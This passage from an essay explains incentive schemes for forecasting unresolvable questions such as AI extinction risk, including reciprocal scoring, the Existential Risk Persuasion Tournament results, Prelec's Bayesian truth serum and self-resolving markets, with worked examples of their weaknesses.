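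Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters straight away for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Suppose two teams of five estimate the chance that AI will kill everyone by 2100, without seeing each other's answers. One team's answers are 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%, so its median is 3%. The other team's answers are 1%, 1%, 2%, 6% and 10%, so its median is 2%. The organiser pays each team more the closer its median is to the other's.

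A forecaster paid for predicting other forecasters has to ask what capable people with the same evidence would conclude, and her own careful estimate is often the best guide. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, a choice people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If forecasters all expect each other to aim for accuracy, it is profitable for each of them to do the same.

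Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), using questions whose answers they could later check. They randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups, which all did the same ten forecasting tasks. One group earned nothing for accuracy, another earned money under a proper scoring rule based on what happened, and the third earned money for matching superforecasters' predictions. The people who predicted the superforecasters were about as accurate as those paid on outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than the one with no accuracy payment. According to Lehmann, those predicting superforecasters also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as the people paid on outcomes.

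This is good evidence that a substitute for the truth can motivate people to work, but the substitute here was unusually good. The participants were ordinary people trying to match superforecasters, whose proven record gave them reason to treat the superforecasters' answer as close to the truth. Lehmann points out that two equally skilled groups predicting each other might behave differently, and that experts might be better at colluding. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their medians were fairly similar, but nobody could check whether they were right.

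Lehmann also cites a 2025 study by Pavel Atanasov and co-authors on low-probability events, which are closer to extinction. Compared with simply asking people, scoring them against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy about as much as a Brier score did. But even an unlikely election result or storm belongs to a class of events that people have seen before. For extinction, the combined forecast may be no closer to the truth than one's own.

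The method can also discourage people from sharing private information. Suppose Ann works at an AI company and has seen confidential test results that convince her the risk is 20%. If she expects the other team's median to be 2%, she will earn more by helping her own team reach 2%. If she weren't paid for her answer, she would have no financial reason to hide her estimate.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

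The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament on such questions from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the four stages. The organisers rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants also predicted one another's answers so that the organisers could use reciprocal scoring on questions about 2100.

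The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Debate between the groups barely narrowed this eightfold difference. This is some evidence against the worry that such a tournament simply rewards people for agreeing, although people may have conformed to their own group and ignored the other.

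By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. These 38 covered subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. On AI, however, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the advances that then occurred, compared with 24.6% for experts, according to Longterm Wiki.

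The AI figures suggest that the superforecasters underestimated progress more than the experts did. But the figures count only events that happened, so someone who gave every possible advance a 100% chance would have beaten both groups on this measure. A fair comparison also has to count the advances that people expected but that didn't occur.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says the organisers wanted to know whether short-term accuracy is linked to forecasts of existential risk. A rough calculation from the Olympiad bet shows how much short-term accuracy could change an estimate of extinction risk. Suppose an observer trusts both groups equally and puts the risk of extinction at 1.7%, the average of their medians. If the observer treats the AI advances as a single event that the experts thought 24.6% likely and the superforecasters 9.7%, the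 experts' share of the weight rises from 50% to 72%, and the estimated risk of extinction rises to about 2.3%. Even this small change assumes that people who judge AI progress better also judge extinction better.

The two methods can also work together. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose paying top forecasters to predict one another's views on long-range risks and on which questions would be most revealing. A list of such questions could have helped Christiano and Yudkowsky, who had trouble finding a near event that both considered relevant. But the forecasters who drew it up could share a mistaken view of what leads to catastrophe. Karger and his coauthors also acknowledge that the gains in information could be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

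### Truth serums and self-resolving markets

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, is designed to reward honest answers even when they are unpopular. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each possible answer. The method pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, and separately rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose people are asked whether the risk of an AI catastrophe this century is above 5%. On average, they predict that 25% will say yes and 75% will say no, but 40% say yes and 60% say no. A "yes" then scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and a "no" scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. (Prelec uses a geometric average of the predictions.) The minority answer earns more because more people gave it than predicted.

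Honest answers should earn more because people's own opinions affect how common they think those opinions are. Someone who thinks the risk is above 5% has at least one example of such a person, herself, and will usually predict more of them than someone who disagrees. She therefore expects the average prediction for the share of "yes" answers to be too low, which makes "yes" the better answer for her. Someone who disagrees expects the same of "no", so "no" is the better answer for him. The argument assumes that people have the same prior beliefs, interpret evidence alike and expect others to be honest.

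Most experiments haven't tested this formula directly. The researchers usually tell participants only that honest answers will earn the most, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". In an experiment by Ray Weaver and Prelec, people who had to part with their earnings gave away 44% of them. People answering hypothetically said they would give 77%, but this fell to 47% among those told that honesty would pay. The promise made answers much more honest, but it may have been false, since honest answers earn the most only if the theory's assumptions hold. Another of their experiments tested the formula more directly by showing participants their scores without any such promise, and these participants claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on.

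Predictions about other people can also improve the combined forecast. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, note that even an unlimited number of honest people can mostly favour the wrong answer. Their method therefore asks some people what they think the average belief will be. Suppose someone who thinks an event is 10% likely expects an average of 22%, and someone who thinks it 50% likely expects an average of 30%. If *a* is the average belief when the event is going to happen and *b* is the average when it isn't, then

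0.1*a* + 0.9*b* = 22% and 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* = 30%,

so *a* is 40% and *b* is 20%. If the actual average is 38%, the method concludes that the event will happen, even though the average person thinks it unlikely.

In an experiment on the prices of NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, this method beat majority voting and an older method of Prelec's. But it requires people to have enough independent evidence, and Chen and colleagues warn that it is poorly suited to cases where everyone relies on the same few sources. Many forecasters of AI catastrophe have read the same arguments. The method is also designed to find a fact that people's scattered evidence can jointly reveal, but whether humanity survives until 2100 may depend on decisions nobody has made yet.

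Self-resolving markets apply a similar idea to trading. The market closes without waiting for the event, and a late forecast or price takes the place of the outcome when traders are paid. With Hanson's automated trader, someone who moves the price from *p* to *q* would earn an amount proportional to

*m* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *m*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)),

where *m* is the final forecast. If a trader raises the price of extinction from 2% to 5% and the final forecast is 4%, she makes a small profit. If it is 2%, she loses. When she expects later forecasters to have all her information and more, her best guess of their answer is her own belief, so she should trade honestly.

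All these schemes can pay people for agreeing on something false. Lehmann's example is a game that pays two players for labelling a picture with the same word. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. The truth serum and reciprocal scoring reduce this problem, but neither removes it. If everyone expects the others to give the conventional answer, giving it can pay at least as well as answering honestly.

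Xi Alice Gao and co-authors saw this happen in a repeated game that used a related method called peer prediction. Each player received a private signal and earned money according to how the players' reports matched. Players soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while people who received a flat fee were more truthful. Coordination was unusually easy in this game and honest reporting took no effort, so the danger is probably smaller for difficult forecasts. But forecasters of extinction can conform without conspiring, because they can see from published estimates what the others are likely to say. In a self-resolving market, a trader who believed the risk was 20% but expected a final forecast of 4% would expect to lose money by moving the price from 2% to her own estimate.
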